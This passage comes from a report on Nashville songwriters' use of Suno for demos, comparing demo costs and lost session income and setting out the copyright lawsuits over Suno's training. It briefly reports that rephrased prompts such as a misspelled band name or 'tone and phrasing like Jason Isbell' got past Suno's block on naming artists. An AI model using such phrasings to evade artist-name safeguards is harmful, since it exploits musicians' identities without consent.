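| Radio Facts | Musicians among 1,003 people, published June 2026 | No separate figure | Backing tracks 26% | Lyrics 31%, ideas 33% |

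All the percentages in the table are shares of everyone who answered, or of all the musicians in Berklee's case. Moises and Tracklib asked only AI users their detailed questions, so the table scales those results down. For example, about 2% of all the producers Tracklib surveyed generate full songs. Tracklib's press release, *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025), gives the figure as 6% of producers, but that must be a share of AI users. The same chart shows 75% using AI to separate stems, and only 32% of all the producers use AI at all.

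LANDR and Tracklib ran their surveys within weeks of each other, but LANDR found that 87% of respondents used AI and Tracklib found 32%. Part of the gap comes from the questions. Tracklib asked, "Do you currently use AI in your music production?" LANDR's figure covers everything from technical work to promotion, so it would include a guitarist who used AI only to plan a marketing campaign. Moises asked whether people had used AI for "music-related work" in the last 12 months, which would include someone who tried it once and gave up. The rest of the gap probably comes from who each company could reach. LANDR sells AI mastering, so its customers like AI, while people who follow Tracklib, a sampling platform, tend to value old recordings.

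In the Moises survey, 78% of professionals used AI, compared with 60% of hobbyists. That fits Harding's picture of working writers adopting the tool to save time. It doesn't show that they used Suno, since the most common task by far was separating a finished recording into its parts, which 71% of the AI users had done.

None of the ten most common tasks in that survey quite describes what Bridges was talking about. A writer who uploads a work tape and gets back a produced version has done more than generate a song "from text prompt" and has received more than a backing track, so they might tick either box, both or neither. The 16% and 27% are the closest published figures for demo use, but they are only a rough guide to it.

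The surveys give even less information about released records. Among Berklee's musicians, 17.5% said they had experimented with AI without releasing any AI-assisted work. Berklee's *BEATL x Adobe Present In Sync* (2026) also reports that 32.7% of all respondents had published something with AI-generated music as its final audio, but those respondents include video creators and marketers who only need a soundtrack. Tempchin's album and Nichols's single would both count as AI-assisted under a loose definition, although listeners hear Suno on one and human performers on the other.

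PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters in the UK, surveyed more than 2,600 members, according to Complete Music Update (2026). In PRS for Music's *More creators now worried about AI music competing with human created music*, 79% said they were worried about that competition. This figure doesn't measure adoption, because songwriters who worry about AI may still use it. In the Moises survey, for example, 58% of the people who used AI were concerned about authenticity.

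### Why the true share is hard to know

People have reasons to hide their use of AI. Hight (2026), in *AI music platform launched in Nashville puts songwriters in control*, a report for the public radio station WPLN, says she kept hearing about songwriters who used AI to change the voices on their demos, but could not get anyone to discuss this private use on the record. She describes AI in the songwriting world as "public protest and private use". Only 6% of respondents to the Sound On Sound survey said they would prefer to conceal their use of AI, but these were people willing to answer questions about it. Many others said they would disclose it if asked, which could mean that nobody finds out.

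Others have reasons to exaggerate how many musicians use Suno. Companies that sell AI tools want musicians to feel left behind, opponents want to alarm lawmakers, and users want to feel they aren't alone. The word "AI" makes it easy to exaggerate because it covers so many kinds of software. WPLN quotes Harvey Mason Jr., head of the Recording Academy, as having seen AI "in every studio, in every session". That may well be true if it includes software that cleans up a vocal or splits a recording into stems, but it wouldn't mean that every session used Suno.

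Listening isn't a reliable test either. The man at the pitch night was sure within seconds, but Gill admits he wanted to hire a singer who turned out to be synthetic. Bryan's critics may have mistaken a song written by people for AI.

Co-writing also makes counting harder, because the share of writers who use Suno can be very different from the share of songs made with it. Suppose that 30% of Nashville's writers used it for every song, and that all the city's writers worked in random groups of three. The chance of a group having no Suno user would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so about two-thirds of songs would involve one. Real writers choose their partners, and Suno users probably seek out other users, which would lower that share of songs. Even so, a writer who never opens Suno could keep running into it, and Anderson could honestly call it ubiquitous even if most writers didn't use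 it.

Suno is best placed to know, but it gave Harding no comment. Axios gives Suno's public totals as more than 100 million people who have tried the service and more than 2 million paying subscribers, but these figures don't show how many are professional songwriters in Tennessee.

The testimony is much stronger evidence than the numbers. People who love Suno, dislike it or sell records in spite of it all describe the same practice, and several name the song, the writers or the artist involved. By the summer of 2026, making demos with Suno was common among Nashville's professional songwriters, and those demos were reaching well-known artists. Most writers who pitch songs to others had plausibly tried it, but no survey establishes that. Bridges was right if he meant that Suno had become a normal way to make a demo there, but his "all" is wrong, since Anderson, Sherwood and Fitchuk work at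 the top of the business without it.

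## Does Suno replace a $10,000 studio session for nothing?

A professional band demo of one song in Nashville usually costs between about $650 and $1,700. A songwriter could buy about a dozen of the cheaper demos for $10,000, or one or more recordings good enough to release. Bridges was closer to right in saying that Suno costs nothing, though it now offers less for free than it did when he said so.

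### What a studio demo costs

Nashville's studio players set minimum rates through Local 257 of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM). The local's *Demonstration Recording Scale*, in force since July 2024, sets the minimum for a three-hour demo session at $170 per player and $340 for the leader. The employer adds 14.09% of wages for pensions and $30 per musician for health and welfare. A leader and four other players therefore cost about $1,314.

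Victoria Banks, a Nashville songwriter who has written hits for Sara Evans, arrives with a work tape and a basic chart. She says it is pretty standard to record five songs in a three-hour session, which means the players cost about $263 a song.

The studio adds less to the cost than the band does. Welcome to 1979's *Rates & Contact* lists a Nashville studio with an engineer at $135 an hour, or $405 for three hours. Some studios require longer bookings, and Blackbird Studio's *Custom Sessions* sets a four-hour minimum. Aaron Beaird's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from a Nashville demo service, lists a singer at $150 to $250 a song. Singers on the union scale for records cost more, with a 2026 minimum of $316 for a soloist in SAG-AFTRA's *2021* to 2026 rate summary. SAG-AFTRA's *Basic Session Rates* apply per hour or per song, whichever comes to more.

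*Rates*, an undated price list from the Nashville producer Dave Tough, lists mixing at $500 a song and general studio work at $75 an hour. A writer who booked a five-song session, paid a singer $200 a song and needed only two hours of mixing per song at the hourly rate would spend about $694 a song. With Tough's full mix, the total would be $1,044 a song.

Writers can also buy a package. Aaron Beaird's *Nashville Recording Studio* (2021) advertised six musicians from $650, for 30 minutes with the band in a session shared with other writers. Pearl Snap Studios' *Nashville Pro Demo*, whose advertised clients include hit writers at Sony and BMG, costs $749. At the upper end, The Bakery's *Full Studio Band, Production & Professional Mix for Your Song* costs $1,499, and Tough charges $1,500 for a five-piece band with live drums, not including the singer.

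The simplest demo, with one guitar and one voice, costs about $300, according to *What Should A Song Demo Cost?* (Dodson, 2019). Dodson, a songwriter with several number-one songs, advises against paying more than $1,000 to $1,300 for any demo. Dodson had met people who paid a publisher $2,500 for a demo and also gave up their publishing rights.

### What $10,000 would buy

Players charge much more for a master, a recording made for release. The *AFM 257 Recording Scale Summary Sheet* set the master rate at $488.29 per player for three hours until the end of January 2026, with the leader again paid double. The same five musicians would cost about $3,493. Adding a 12-hour day at Welcome to 1979 with an engineer ($950) and one of Tough's mixes ($500) brings the total to $4,943. That leaves out several things a release normally needs, including the producer, extra instruments, backing singers,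 vocal editing and mastering listed in Dave Moody's *Recording In Nashville Using The World's Best Musicians*.

So $10,000 is a believable price for one carefully produced single, though it could also cover three songs on a tighter budget. Wolf's listing, *Live Nashville World Class Production per song cost minimum of 3 songs*, advertises top-studio recordings at two different prices, $2,500 and $3,000 a song, so the minimum order would cost $7,500 or $9,000.

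A budget of $10,000 would not go far on a major artist's album. Sound On Sound reports that the production coordinator booked three days, with two three-hour blocks a day, for the April 2025 sessions that produced "Choosin' Texas". At master scale, a five-player band would cost about $21,000 for that time. The players learned each song from a work tape or a fuller demo, and Suno replaces only that tape or demo when a writer uses it to pitch songs.

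Bridges didn't say how many songs his $10,000 covered, but he had just been talking about demos, and that figure is at least six times too high for a single demo. He may have been thinking of an actor-musician's recording budget rather than a staff songwriter's.

### What Suno costs

Suno has a free plan and two paid ones, Pro and Premier. Suno's *What type of plan do I have?* says the free plan's 50 daily credits are enough for ten songs. The download limits below come from Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, the prices from Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*, and the monthly song estimates from Tech Jack Solutions.

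| Plan | Price | Songs, by Suno's estimate | Downloads since 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | About 10 a day | Up to 7 in total |
| Pro | $10 a month, or $96 a year | Up to 500 a month | 20 a month |
| Premier | $30 a month, or $288 a year | Up to 2,000 a month | 60 a month, unlimited through Studio |

Paying subscribers had unlimited downloads when Bridges spoke in June. Suno has since limited downloads and sells extra ones. *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) says the limit is meant to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk.

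The free plan may now be tighter than the table suggests. Mubert's *Suno Download Limits*, a rival company's summary of Suno's help pages as of October, says accounts opened since 3 September get only occasional trial downloads. Free users also get v6-mini, the smallest of the new models, and Shulman's *Introducing v6* (2026) says the flagship v6 is for subscribers only. But CostBench's *Suno Free Plan 2026* lists an eight-minute upload limit for free users, rather than the 60 seconds in Suno's older instructions, so a whole work tape would fit.

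A free user can still share any song by link, so a writer could send a publisher a demo without paying Suno. But the free plan allows only non-commercial use, and pitching a song for money is hard to call non-commercial. A working writer's demos therefore realistically cost $96 a year, which is what Maggie Reaves, the Nashville writer who finishes about 200 songs a year, told Harding she pays. She used to save up for demos that cost $500 each.

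Pro's new cap of 240 downloads a year would just about cover one version of each of her songs. Unused downloads expire every month, so she would have to spread them out. The cap would not be enough if she downloaded two versions of each song to combine the best parts, as the part-time musician in RealClearBooks did.

### What "nothing" leaves out

That musician reported needing many attempts to get two good versions, followed by editing and a new vocal. One version sounded like a hit until a hideous drum sound started in the second verse. Others had discordant moments or went emotionally flat. The musician paid $15 for a subscription, which matches neither of Suno's listed prices, and estimated that comparable work with a producer, players and engineers would once have cost thousands of dollars and taken a couple of days.

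The subscription covered some arranging, which a band demo doesn't always include. The musician got the ideas for a minor chord in the bridge, a final chorus an octave higher and mandolin parts from Suno, and might otherwise have paid a top producer for them.

Version 6 should lead to fewer discarded attempts. According to Shulman, users can now change one word of a lyric, or give one chorus to a gospel choir, without regenerating the rest. Changing the words after recording a studio demo means bringing the singer back.

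Suno's sound is usually good enough for a pitch but may not be for a record. Harding, writing about the models of late 2025, compared it to a dated, over-compressed MP3 with a grainy, overly pitch-corrected voice. Reaves told him that 70% of what she got was solid enough to play in the car. An artist who likes the demo will normally still pay for a master, and may have trouble reproducing the demo's sound. Lefsetz recounts that Kenny Chesney wanted to copy an instrument from a Suno demo, but it was a blend of guitar and keyboard, and Kenny Greenberg told him he could only get close.

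### Forty songs a year

These costs are for a writer who demos 40 songs a year, pays for all of them alone and needs a singer. The band package costs $650 and the singer $200. The union figures assume eight sessions of five songs each, with two hours of mixing per song. The home recording figure assumes the writer already owns the equipment and can play every part.

| Method | Cost per song | Cost of 40 songs |
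|---|---|---|
| Band package with hired singer | $850 | $34,000 |
| Union sessions booked by the writer | About $694 | About $27,750 |
| Home recording with hired singer | $200 | $8,000 |
| Suno Pro with hired singer | $202.40 | $8,096 |
| Suno Pro with synthetic singer | $2.40 | $96 |

Suno's limits would hardly matter to this writer, who could generate about 150 versions of each song and download six. The time involved matters more. If each Suno demo took two hours of generating, listening and editing, the year's demos would take 80 hours. At $25 an hour, that time is worth $2,000, about twenty times the price of the subscription. Building the tracks at home could easily take eight hours each, or 320 hours in all. Both durations are guesses, but the time saved would explain why someone who can already record at home would bother with Suno.

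Using Suno instead of the band package saves more than Bridges's $10,000 after 12 songs. His figure is a better estimate of what a busy songwriter would save in a year than of what one session costs.

However, the writer saves $34,000 only if they would otherwise have paid for 40 band demos, and few people would have. Someone who used to pay for ten and leave the other thirty songs as work tapes saves about $8,400. Co-writers usually split the bill, so a writer with two partners on every song would save about a third of that.

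### Whose income it was

In the union version of this example, a five-song session costs about $3,469. The players and their benefit funds get $1,314, the singers $1,000, the mixing engineer $750, and the studio and its engineer $405. If the writer switches entirely to Suno, each player other than the leader loses eight sessions, or $1,360 in wages, over the year. The singers lose $8,000 between them, because they are paid by the song, not by the session.

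Ian Fitchuk, the producer of "Golden Hour", told Harding that musicians once made six figures playing only for demo scale. At the current rate, an ordinary player would need almost 590 sessions to earn $100,000 in a year, or more than two every working day, and a leader would need half as many. Only people in constant demand could make a living this way, and they depended on a very large number of writers and publishers each buying a few demos.

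Most of the evidence that AI is now taking away this income comes from interviews. There seems to be no public union count of lost demo sessions, and no employment series that separates Nashville's demo players from other musicians. AFM (2026) called a rally during its contract talks to demand consent, credit and compensation when AI companies use musicians' work, but the rally doesn't show whether demo players have lost income, or how much.

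The most specific testimony comes from Michael McFarland, a Cleveland musician who works with songwriting circles in Nashville. He says songwriters paid $400 to $800 for one person to play the guitars, record the vocals and program the drums. In WYSU's *Northeast Ohio musicians grapple with pros and cons of AI* (2026), broadcast in February, he said he had not had a project of that kind in six months. McFarland isn't simply hostile to Suno, since he uses it himself to try songs in other genres. But he is only one freelancer, and his loss of work could have causes other than Suno.

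The Decoder, summarising a Rolling Stone investigation, also reports that demo musicians and studio assistants are getting "fewer and fewer gigs". The producer A.B. Eastwood told the Nashville Banner, in an article republished by Nashville Scene, that colleagues were already losing money to generative AI, especially mastering engineers and others who work on a recording after the session. These accounts don't show how much work or income has been lost, but they come from people in different jobs and cities.

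Suno has also advertised that Studio eliminates "the need to hire session musicians for missing parts", according to Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*. Session musicians still find work at the top of the business, though. The drummer Jerry Roe, an angry critic of the technology industry, had just stepped out of a major-label session when Nashville Scene reached him in early 2026.

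Forecasts are more dramatic and have less evidence behind them. Lili McGrady of the certification company Humanable told the Banner in late 2025 that human creators would lose at least 24% of their royalties within two years, or more than $5 billion a year. The figures imply total royalties of about $21 billion. She called the estimate conservative but didn't explain how she reached it. It also combines AI music with streaming fraud, so even an accurate forecast wouldn't show how much tools like Suno contributed. Her company also benefits if musicians are alarmed.

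A bigger problem is that McGrady was forecasting royalties. Demo guitarists earn session fees, which can disappear or continue regardless of what happens to royalties.

### Would anyone have paid for those demos?

Suno's defenders can argue that many of its demos don't replace paid work. Reaves had to save up for $500 demos and could never have bought 200 a year, and Samuel Smith's generated arrangements for "Horizon" replaced his own guitar playing, not a hired musician's. But Reaves did pay for some demos, and she saw immediately that Suno "could replace that", so her account is also evidence of lost work.

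The argument that demo work was shrinking anyway has better support. In Greenberg's account, as Lefsetz reports it, the publishers' demo money disappeared before Suno arrived. Trannie Anderson called AI "the final nail in the coffin" of the demo studio system, which implies that the system was already in decline. By 2019 Dodson was telling writers that a co-writer with recording skills would usually make the demo for free, and that a home studio would leave only the singer's fee to pay. An undated American Songwriter article says that one patient person building up a track can match a good band demo. The union, AFM Local 257, also adapted by creating a rate of at least $100 a song for players who record their parts at home or over the internet.

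Home recording explains much of what happened to demo bands, but not McFarland's lost income, because he is the person who replaced the band. Home recording still left work for a skilled producer and usually a singer, and Suno can do both jobs. His account also suggests a different threat to paid demos. Some publishers are so wary of AI that they want to return to plain work tapes as proof that a human wrote the song. If that preference spreads, writers won't need Suno or a demo studio.

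The most hopeful argument is that a better demo leads to a paid session. Joe Nichols recorded "Say La V" after hearing it as a Suno demo, and The Decoder reports that a star wanted to record a song after its writer sent an AI demo made almost on the spot. Ruaidhri Mannion, who teaches music at Brunel University of London, told Fortune that such tools could give more people the confidence to approach an ensemble or an orchestra, much as cheap recording software made music more accessible. Mannion is describing a hope, but Smith, who took his arrangements to live players, is an example of how it could work.

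The Nashville examples are weaker than they look, because an artist who needs ten songs for an album will hire musicians for ten songs, whoever made the demos. Suno may change which song gets recorded without adding a session. For an ordinary player, one extra master session would make up for almost three lost demo sessions, so the writer with 40 songs would have to generate about three extra master sessions a year to leave that player no worse off. Those sessions might also go to other players, since artists don't necessarily record with the musicians who played on the demos. Demo singers would benefit least from extra master sessions, because the artist sings the finished song.

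## Whose music did Suno learn from, and was that lawful?

Bridges called AI "an amalgamation of all our wisdom, our soul, our things", which is close to a literal description of the Suno models people were using that summer. In August 2024, Suno told a US court that its training data, the recordings and text its models learn from, included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As Suno and Udio admit training AI with unlicensed music*. That meant tens of millions of recordings. In the same filing, quoted in Engadget's *AI startup argues scraping every song on the internet is 'fair use'*, Suno said it was "no secret" that these recordings presumably included songs belonging to the record companies suing it.

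A court in Munich ruled in July 2026 that this was unlawful. No US court has ruled on it, and a ruling in the main American case is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

Some people in Nashville think Suno should have asked permission before training on music. The week TheWrap wrote about Bridges, Adam Paddock, a musician there, announced that AI companies had trained models on 48 of his songs, more than 70% of his catalogue. In *Nashville Musician Adam Paddock Says AI Companies Used His Music Without Consent*, Piner (2026) quotes him as saying he never agreed to it and that artists need a way to opt out. Paddock also complained on behalf of his co-writers, producers, engineers and "every instrumentalist that played on every song", and said somebody would have to pay.

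Piner doesn't explain how Paddock found the 48 songs or which companies used them. Paddock mentions Suno only to dismiss its songs as "half-baked", so his complaint isn't direct evidence against it. But if Suno collected almost everything of reasonable quality, it probably collected whatever he had online at the time.

### Patterns and passages

During training, the software makes predictions about a recording, compares them with the actual recording, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. Over millions of songs, the model reduces the error mostly by learning general patterns. In country music, for example, the snare drum usually lands on the second and fourth beats, and the last chorus is usually the biggest. Nobody owns patterns like these, and the finished model doesn't contain a folder of recordings.

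The same process can store particular passages. A famous song may appear in the data many times, as the original release, a remaster, a lyric video and a dozen live versions. Given the title and first line, the most accurate prediction is the rest of the song, so training pushes the weights toward reproducing it. This is called memorisation, and much of the legal argument depends on how often it happens.

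Suno describes its program as learning only in a general way. In its September 2026 court filing, Suno (2026) admitted showing the program tens of millions of recordings "in order to derive statistical insights about them". The Munich judges preferred a comparison with JPEG pictures and MP3 files, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Those formats discard much of the original, but a computer can still rebuild something recognisable from what is left.

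### How the labels got a Chuck Berry song out of it

In their first complaint, filed in June 2024, the record companies included examples of generated songs that were similar to recordings they owned. They had used very specific prompts to make them, according to 404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued*. The prompt "1954 rock and roll billy haley comets" produced songs that they said copied Bill Haley's style and melody. They also reported 29 outputs in the style of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, lists more examples from the suits against Suno and its competitor Udio, including B.B. King's "The Thrill Is Gone" and Green Day's "American Idiot".

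Someone who types a year, a genre and the name of a band is aiming at a particular record, and 29 matches mean little without the number of misses. The best evidence is the accidental appearance of producer tags, the short spoken or sung signatures that some producers put on their tracks. Music Business Worldwide's *Major record companies sue AI music generators Suno, Udio for ‘mass infringement’* quotes the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the labels, as saying that the tags of the producer CashMoneyAP and the singer Jason Derulo had turned up in Suno's songs. Few users would ask for another producer's tag, and it has no musical function that would explain its presence.

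Under US law, the copyright in a sound recording (one particular recorded performance) doesn't stop anyone from making a new recording that imitates it, however closely. The labels therefore offered the similar songs mainly as proof that Suno must have copied their recordings to build the model. Five weeks later, Suno largely conceded that it had. The examples still matter to Suno's defence, because a judge will probably be more sympathetic if the model learned the general sound of rock and roll than if it can reproduce "Johnny B. Goode".

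Shulman responded to the lawsuit by saying that Suno was built to make new music, "not to memorize and regurgitate pre-existing content", and didn't let users refer to specific artists, according to ABC News' *Music record labels sue AI song-generators Suno and Udio for copyright infringement*. The labels' misspelled "billy haley" may have got past that block. The RIAA replied that Suno had "literally been caught on tape" doing what Shulman denied, the Los Angeles Times' *Major record labels sue AI companies for allegedly stealing copyrighted music* (2024) reports.

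GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, later ran a better-documented test. It chose six well-known songs, among them "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Its prompts contained only the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, with no instructions about the tune. *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), the law firm SKW Schwarz's analysis of the judgment, reports that GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts per song to get the outputs it took to court.

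Suno argued that any similarity came from GEMA's prompts, which had narrowed the model's search space, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. The argument has some merit, because a user who tries once has well under a 1% chance of getting a result that takes 176 attempts. But a prompt with no notes in it can't supply a melody, however often someone repeats it, so the tune had to come from the model. For at least one song, the model produced it within four attempts.

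A Nashville writer who uploads a work tape is less likely to get somebody else's song back, because the words and melody are new. But the parts Suno adds could still copy existing music. Most people would notice the chorus of "Mambo No. 5" in their demo, but few would recognise a guitar line from an obscure album.

### The case in Boston

Nine companies belonging to Universal, Sony and Warner, the three major record groups, sued Suno in Boston on 24 June 2024. They didn't know exactly what Suno had copied, and Suno wouldn't tell them, so they listed 560 recordings as examples. The court process later gave them access to the training data, where they found tens of thousands more. In August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV refused to let them add 61,026 works to the case but suggested a separate suit. Universal and Sony filed one over 60,202 recordings on 18 September, according to *Universal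 and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) by PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright cases against AI companies.

The labels also allege that Suno took many of the recordings from YouTube by stream-ripping, which means saving a stream as a permanent file. YouTube tries to prevent this with a "rolling cipher", a changing code that hides the location of the audio from ordinary downloading software. Suno admits that it got training audio from YouTube with a tool called YT-DLP, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), but it denies breaking the law.

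In 2024 Suno told the court that its collection abided by "paywalls, password protections, and the like". It later admitted that the collection included YouTube streams saved with a downloading tool. The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, since anyone can play most songs on YouTube without a password, but the earlier description was generous.

Bypassing a technical protection is a separate offence under US copyright law, so Suno could win on training and still lose on the downloads. Suno disputes whether the cipher is the kind of protection the law covers, and whether the labels have the right to sue over it. It also accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights to extend a monopoly over music.

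The labels want up to $9 billion in the second suit, plus as much as $2,500 for each act of bypassing the cipher, according to the French technology site Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026). The $9 billion is the legal maximum for wilful infringement, $150,000, multiplied by 60,202 recordings. It is more than the $5.4 billion at which investors recently valued Suno. Courts rarely award the maximum on this scale, and a settlement would probably be far lower. The AI company Anthropic settled with book authors for about $3,000 a book, and at that rate the labels' recordings would cost Suno about $181 million.

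On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he decides whether the training at issue in the first was fair use. The parties have until 22 June 2027 to file motions that could settle the question without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

### Would a US court call it fair use?

Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors together: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to language models trained on books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, William Alsup found that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, Vince Chhabria found for Meta, largely because the authors who sued brought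 little evidence of harm to their sales. Neither ruling binds the court in Boston.

Suno's best argument is about purpose. It says any copying took place in a back-end process, unseen by the public, to make a new product. In the preliminary statement of its first answer, Suno (2024) describes the tool as "designed for originality" and says people use it to create new songs. Alsup accepted a similar argument about books and called the training highly transformative, meaning that it used the works in a very different way. The labels answer that Suno sells music that entertains and moves people just as their own recordings do. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, the Supreme Court held that a commercial use with the same purpose as the original is harder to excuse. Suno only makes music, whereas a chatbot trained on novels can also do unrelated things, such as answer questions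 about tax.

The nature of the work, a factor that seldom decides a case, favours the labels because songs are creative and the law protects creative works more strongly than collections of facts. Suno can reply that it wanted only the patterns in the songs, which no one owns.

Suno copied tens of millions of whole recordings, but the amount it took may not defeat its defence. US courts have allowed companies to copy entire computer programs to study how they work, as long as the copies stayed out of public view, and neither Alsup nor Chhabria held the copying of whole books against the training itself. Memorisation would weaken this defence, because parts of the copied recordings would then reach the public in the songs Suno generates.

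The fiercest disagreement is over whether a generated song that doesn't copy any particular recording still harms the market for the recordings the model learned from. The labels say it does, by dilution, meaning that many cheap new songs take listeners and income away from the old ones. They cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its new daily uploads in July 2026. The musician Anthony Justice likewise argues in the *First Amended Complaint* (2025) of a proposed class action that Suno's tracks compete directly with the music it copied.

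The San Francisco judges disagreed about dilution. Chhabria thought it would often defeat a fair use defence if authors could prove it. Alsup compared the argument to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates more competitors. Chhabria's theory fits music better than books, because a generated song takes three minutes to hear and can go straight onto the same playlists as the originals. The labels still have to prove dilution. Deezer's figure doesn't prove it, because it counts uploads, which may attract hardly any listeners, and includes tracks made by other generators.

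The labels can also argue that Suno deprived them of licence fees, and Suno's recent deals with other music companies show that such licences exist. But both judges refused to count lost fees for AI training as harm, because a company owes those fees only if it needed permission.

The market factor would do little to help the demo musicians who have lost work. It protects the market for a copyrighted work, not for someone's labour, and a guitarist paid by the session usually owns no copyright in the recording.

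The labels have a stronger case than the authors did, because they can point to a Suno product that competes with their own, an admission about YouTube and some recognisable outputs. Two judges have already accepted in principle that a machine may learn from copyrighted work, which helps Suno. The outcome probably depends on how much market harm the labels can document, and their first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027.

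### What the Munich court decided

GEMA's case was about compositions rather than recordings. The American exception for imitations doesn't apply to compositions, so a generated track that reproduces a melody can infringe copyright even if every sound on it is new.

The court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. It found that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model had memorised the six songs, so storing the models on German servers counted as copying the songs. It held Suno, not its users, responsible for the outputs. Germany has a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, but the judges said it doesn't cover keeping whole works inside a model. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, another law firm's analysis, calls this the first European ruling that training done entirely outside the EU can create copyright liability in Germany.

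Suno had trained its models in the US, so the judges applied American law to the training and did their own fair use analysis. They found that all four factors went against Suno. They held that its outputs hadn't transformed the songs, that it had taken the songs' creative substance, and that its copies hadn't stayed hidden. They treated the bypassing of YouTube's cipher as a sign of bad faith. On market harm, they pointed to YouTube tutorials on making covers of well-known songs with Suno, and said Suno hadn't proved that this did no damage.

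The Munich court also explained why the American book cases didn't help Suno. According to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music*, the court reasoned that the models in those cases hadn't reproduced the training material for users, whereas Suno had done so in response to simple prompts.

This makes the ruling narrower than the celebrations suggested. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents it as confirmation that AI companies need a licence and must pay. *The GEMA v Suno verdict dropped today*, from the musicology site Musicologize, points out that without memorisation, the arguments that Suno's songs replace the originals and that training transformed nothing become much weaker. Songs as well known in Germany as these six are the most likely to be memorised, so we can conclude little from the result about an album track by Adam Paddock.

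Copyright experts still debate memorisation heavily, according to Pinsent Masons lawyers quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *German court’s AI ruling ‘remarkable’*. The Freelance reports that a British court took the opposite view to the German court in a case that the picture agency Getty brought over an image generator.

The judges ordered Suno to stop training on the six songs, even in the US, and to stop offering in Germany any models that contain them. Suno must also disclose how it has used the songs since July 2023 and is liable for damages, though the court hasn't set an amount. The ruling isn't final, and Suno said it would explore its options, including an appeal. Saylor doesn't have to follow the Munich court's reading of US law.

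### Who else is suing

By December 2026 Suno faced claims in at least four countries.

| Claimant | Where | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, first suit | Boston | 560 recordings | Motions that could decide it due June 2027 |
| Universal and Sony, second suit | Boston | 60,202 recordings | Suno asked for a pause, October 2026 |
| Warner | Boston | Its part of the first suit | Settled, November 2025 |
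| Anthony Justice and two companies | Massachusetts | Proposed class action for music creators | Amended complaint, September 2025 |
| Round Hill Music, a publisher | US | Copyright, with damages of perhaps $1 billion | Filed August 2026 |
| Jason Isbell and three others | Massachusetts | Musicians' names and identities | Filed 31 August 2026 |
| Owners of Elvis Presley's music rights | California | Music, voice and likeness | Filed by November 2026 |
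| Eight Mile Style, Eminem's publisher | California | Songs, voice and likeness | Added 108 songs, November 2026 |
| SOCAN | Canada | Members' songs | Filed September 2026 |
| Koda | Denmark | Members' songs | Filed November 2025 |
| GEMA | Munich | Six compositions | Won July 2026, not final |

Isbell's case differs most from the others. He filed it with David Lowery of the band Cracker, the Texas blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. *Jason Isbell Leads New Class Action Lawsuit Against Suno AI* (Trigger, 2026) reports their claim that Suno built musicians' identities into its model and profits when users put their names into prompts. Suno blocks a direct request for a song that sounds like Isbell, but Trigger writes that asking for "tone and phrasing like Jason Isbell" gets around the block.

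This approach has two advantages for performers. Many musicians have sold the rights to their recordings, but they usually still own the rights to their names and identities. Fair use is a defence to copyright claims, so a win for Suno against Universal and Sony wouldn't end Isbell's case. The approach's weakness is that Isbell has to show that Suno itself exploits the names, even though users type them.

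The owners of Presley's and Eminem's music rights sued separately in California, and their claims also cover the artists' voices and likenesses. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that they want hundreds of millions of dollars. Eight Mile Style sought $47.7 million of that before it added the 108 songs, according to Klein (2026), in *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'*.

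SOCAN, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers in Canada, filed its claim in the Federal Court on 2 September. As Saunders notes, it has posted audio comparisons between its members' songs and Suno's versions on its website, so anyone can judge how similar they are. The comparisons have the same weakness as the labels' examples from 2024, since listeners hear only the pairs that SOCAN selected.

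### The deal with Warner

Warner left the Boston case in November 2025, when it settled with Suno and agreed to license music to it. Suno promised new models in return. Suno later signed similar agreements with BMG, a German music company that owns recordings and publishing rights, and Believe, a French company that distributes independent artists' music.

TheWrap's article about Bridges attaches a figure of $500 million to the Warner dispute, but there is no good support for it. Music Business Worldwide, which has followed the case closely, gives no sum for the settlement. Damages for the 560 recordings in the first suit would come to only $84 million, even at the legal maximum of $150,000 each. Universal and Sony sued alongside Warner in that case and are still pursuing it.

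Musicians may still object when their record company makes a licensing deal. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner over its AI licensing, and Universal over a similar deal with Udio. According to Bristows, the union says the labels neither pay nor inform the musicians who played on the recordings they license for training. A Nashville session player could therefore lose demo work to Suno while a label earns money by letting Suno train on that player's old recordings.

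### Is version 6 a clean start?

The v6 models, which replaced Suno's older ones on 9 September 2026, were its first under these agreements. The song Bridges played for Von in June, and every demo "all the guys in Nashville" had made by then, came from models trained before the licences took effect.

Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch", on different data from earlier versions. He listed music licensed from the partners, user data and, most importantly in his view, what the team had learned about what people want. He said the data included nothing from Universal or Sony.

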